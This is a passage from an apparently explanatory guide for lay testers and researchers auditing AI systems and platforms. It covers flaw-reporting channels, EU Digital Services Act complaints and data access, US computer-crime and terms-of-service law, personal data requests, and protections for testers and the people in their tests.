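The Instacart finding went to several of these, but most testers have no consumer organisation supporting them and find it harder to choose where to report. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found that even researchers often did not know which existed or what they accepted.

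Many company programmes cover security flaws but exclude bias or misinformation. OpenAI, for example, has one form for security researchers and another for ordinary users to report objectionable content. Only three of the 12 reporting systems accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's security form, the AI Incident Database, and the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers handle security flaws. The number of required answers ranges from four on OpenAI's security form to about 20 on the one from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

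Two public databases are more promising places to report lay findings about any company's AI. The AI Incident Database collects incidents that have already appeared in the news. The AI Vulnerability Database receives reports from IndieLabel and also takes cases directly from users, through a form with six required fields.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard reports for flaws in general-purpose AI, company programmes that accept more than security bugs and protect testers from legal action, and a shared way to distribute reports. FLARE-AI puts much of this into practice. On its website, users first indicate whether the problem has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. They then complete a form with as few as six required fields, and can download the report or send it to several companies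 and databases at once. Sending it to several companies would help when a flaw affects more than one chatbot, because companies seldom share reports with competitors.

Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. They consulted 49 experts from companies, universities and other organisations, and the trial users were security researchers, so it is unclear how easily a teenager could complete the form. FLARE-AI also does not prepare complaints for regulators.

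In the European Union, users can complain to a national regulator about breaches of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. X argued that Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was exceeding its powers in the way it handles these complaints, but lost in Ireland's High Court (*Elon Musk's 'X' loses High Court challenge handling of complaints*, The Irish Times, 2026). Complaints are especially important because courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking the act (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

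A complaint should use the law's definitions. The act bans platforms from using profiling to target advertisements at minors, but it counts as advertising only content that someone has paid the platform to promote. On TikTok, Solarova and colleagues found no sign of profiling in such advertisements on accounts registered to minors, but influencers' paid partnerships and brands' own promotional videos closely matched those accounts' interests. The ban mostly doesn't cover this practice, even though a newspaper could reasonably summarize it as "TikTok targets teenagers with advertising".

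### Terms of service and American law

Many platforms' terms, including LinkedIn's user agreement, forbid false identities and automated data collection. These rules affect some tests much more than others. Mosnar and colleagues used programs to run TikTok accounts and collect data automatically, and the young adults who tested Instagram gave false ages. Mara and Joel could test TikTok's "Not Interested" button by hand, using accounts with their real ages.

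A tester who breaks a service's terms has broken a contract. In the United States, people long feared that this could also be a crime, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to look for discrimination. A federal court in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaking a website's terms would not by itself violate the act, but its ruling does not bind other courts. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), though it left open whether a contract or policy alone could make access unlawful.

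Neither ruling stops a company from closing accounts or suing for breach of contract. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had used a browser extension to record the political advertisements they saw.

Copyright law can also apply if a test involves getting around a digital lock. Longpre and colleagues note that the US Copyright Office exempts some research of this kind, but someone who only uses an app and records the results does not need the exemption. They also support "safe harbours", which are promises to protect people who test in good faith and report responsibly. A tester should check the scope of such a promise first, since one written for security research may not cover an audit for bias.

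### Researcher access in the European Union

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission has designated about 25 of them, including TikTok, Instagram and LinkedIn. In August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) explains that ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the act has no category for very large AI services.

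The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out who qualifies:

| | Public data | Non-public data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at nonprofits | Researchers affiliated with a research institution |
| Who receives the application | The platform | A national regulator, through an online portal |
| Purpose | Studying systemic risks in the EU | Studying those risks or what platforms do to reduce them |
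| Conditions | No commercial interests, disclosed funding, secure handling of data, no more data than necessary | The same, and free publication of the results |

Systemic risks include discrimination and harm to minors or to people's mental well-being. Ordinary users mostly can't get the non-public data because they don't belong to a research institution. The other route, which covers only data that is already public, such as posts, doesn't require that affiliation. Two friends using it would still have to show that they could protect the data and needed it to study a risk to European society, and they would not get a record of what the platform recommended to each user.

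Users could instead take their hypothesis to a university. The women who tested LinkedIn, for example, could ask a research team to request records of how many people men's and women's posts reach. The regulator normally has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to send the platform a formal request or explain why it will not. The platform may then reply that it does not have the data. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* points out that the researcher and the regulator have little opportunity to verify that claim.

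The act is also starting to affect terms of service. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that after the Commission fined X in December 2025, the company agreed to stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect public data automatically. The Commission accepted X's plan in July 2026 and gave the company six months to carry it out, although a board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient. The change will not help users who don't qualify as researchers.

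### Requesting your own data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds on them. The copy is normally free, and the company usually has a month to reply. California gives its residents a similar right against many businesses, with a 45-day limit. Many services also let users download their data from the settings.

The exported data can supply part of a log. A chatbot export may contain every message and reply with its date, which gives the tester ready-made input-output pairs. A list of watched videos can show whether two people testing a feed followed their viewing rules. The data may also cover the period before the user suspected anything, which would provide the baseline that many of the LinkedIn tests lacked.

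A data export can have gaps, as Mosnar and colleagues found with TikTok's. To check for them, a tester can record the screen while using the service for ten minutes, then request the data and compare it with the recording. Exports may also omit the settings or the software version, so the tester should write these down during the test. Before sharing a file, the tester should remove private messages, contact details and anything else that identifies other people.

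### Protecting testers and the people in the pictures

Mara and Joel needed their friends' permission to upload the portraits to the app and separate permission to publish them, because a friend might agree to the first and refuse the second. Removing names does not make a face anonymous, and the log may also reveal details such as the person's ethnicity. One practitioner in the study by Deng and colleagues worried that users would share other people's photos, or their race and gender, for the sake of an audit.

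Testers can avoid some of these problems by using their own faces or the sample faces supplied with a tool. They can also use computer-generated faces, but a filter may treat these differently from photographs. If someone refuses to have their picture published, testers can report the measurements without it, though readers then can't check the label themselves.

Teenagers notice things that adults miss, but an organiser who recruits them should get permission from both the teenagers and their parents, and let anyone stop without giving a reason. A filter can change a teenager's face in a hurtful way in front of classmates, so sample faces are a better default. For tests likely to bring up sexual or violent material, adults can run accounts registered to invented teenagers, as in the Instagram test. Solarova and colleagues went further by using programs to play the videos, so no child had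 to see them.

Adults need protection too. Deng and colleagues compare auditors to content moderators, whose work can cause lasting psychological harm, and add that the people best able to recognise a harm often belong to the group it affects, so they may suffer most from looking for it. Short sessions help, as does a rule to stop once auditors have enough examples to support the claim.

Testers should never try to produce child sexual abuse material, and if they come across it, they should not take a screenshot or send it to anyone as proof. Possessing it can be a crime, even as evidence and even if the images were made by AI. FLARE-AI blocks reports about such material and directs users to the appropriate authorities. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on it.

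Finally, a tester can lose their account. TikTok banned 20 of the accounts that Mosnar and colleagues used, which mattered little because the researchers had created those accounts for the audit. For testing filters and most feeds, a new account is safer than one that holds years of photos and messages. A new account would be of little use for testing a post's reach on LinkedIn, because it has no followers. Anyone who tests with their main account there should download their contacts and posts first.
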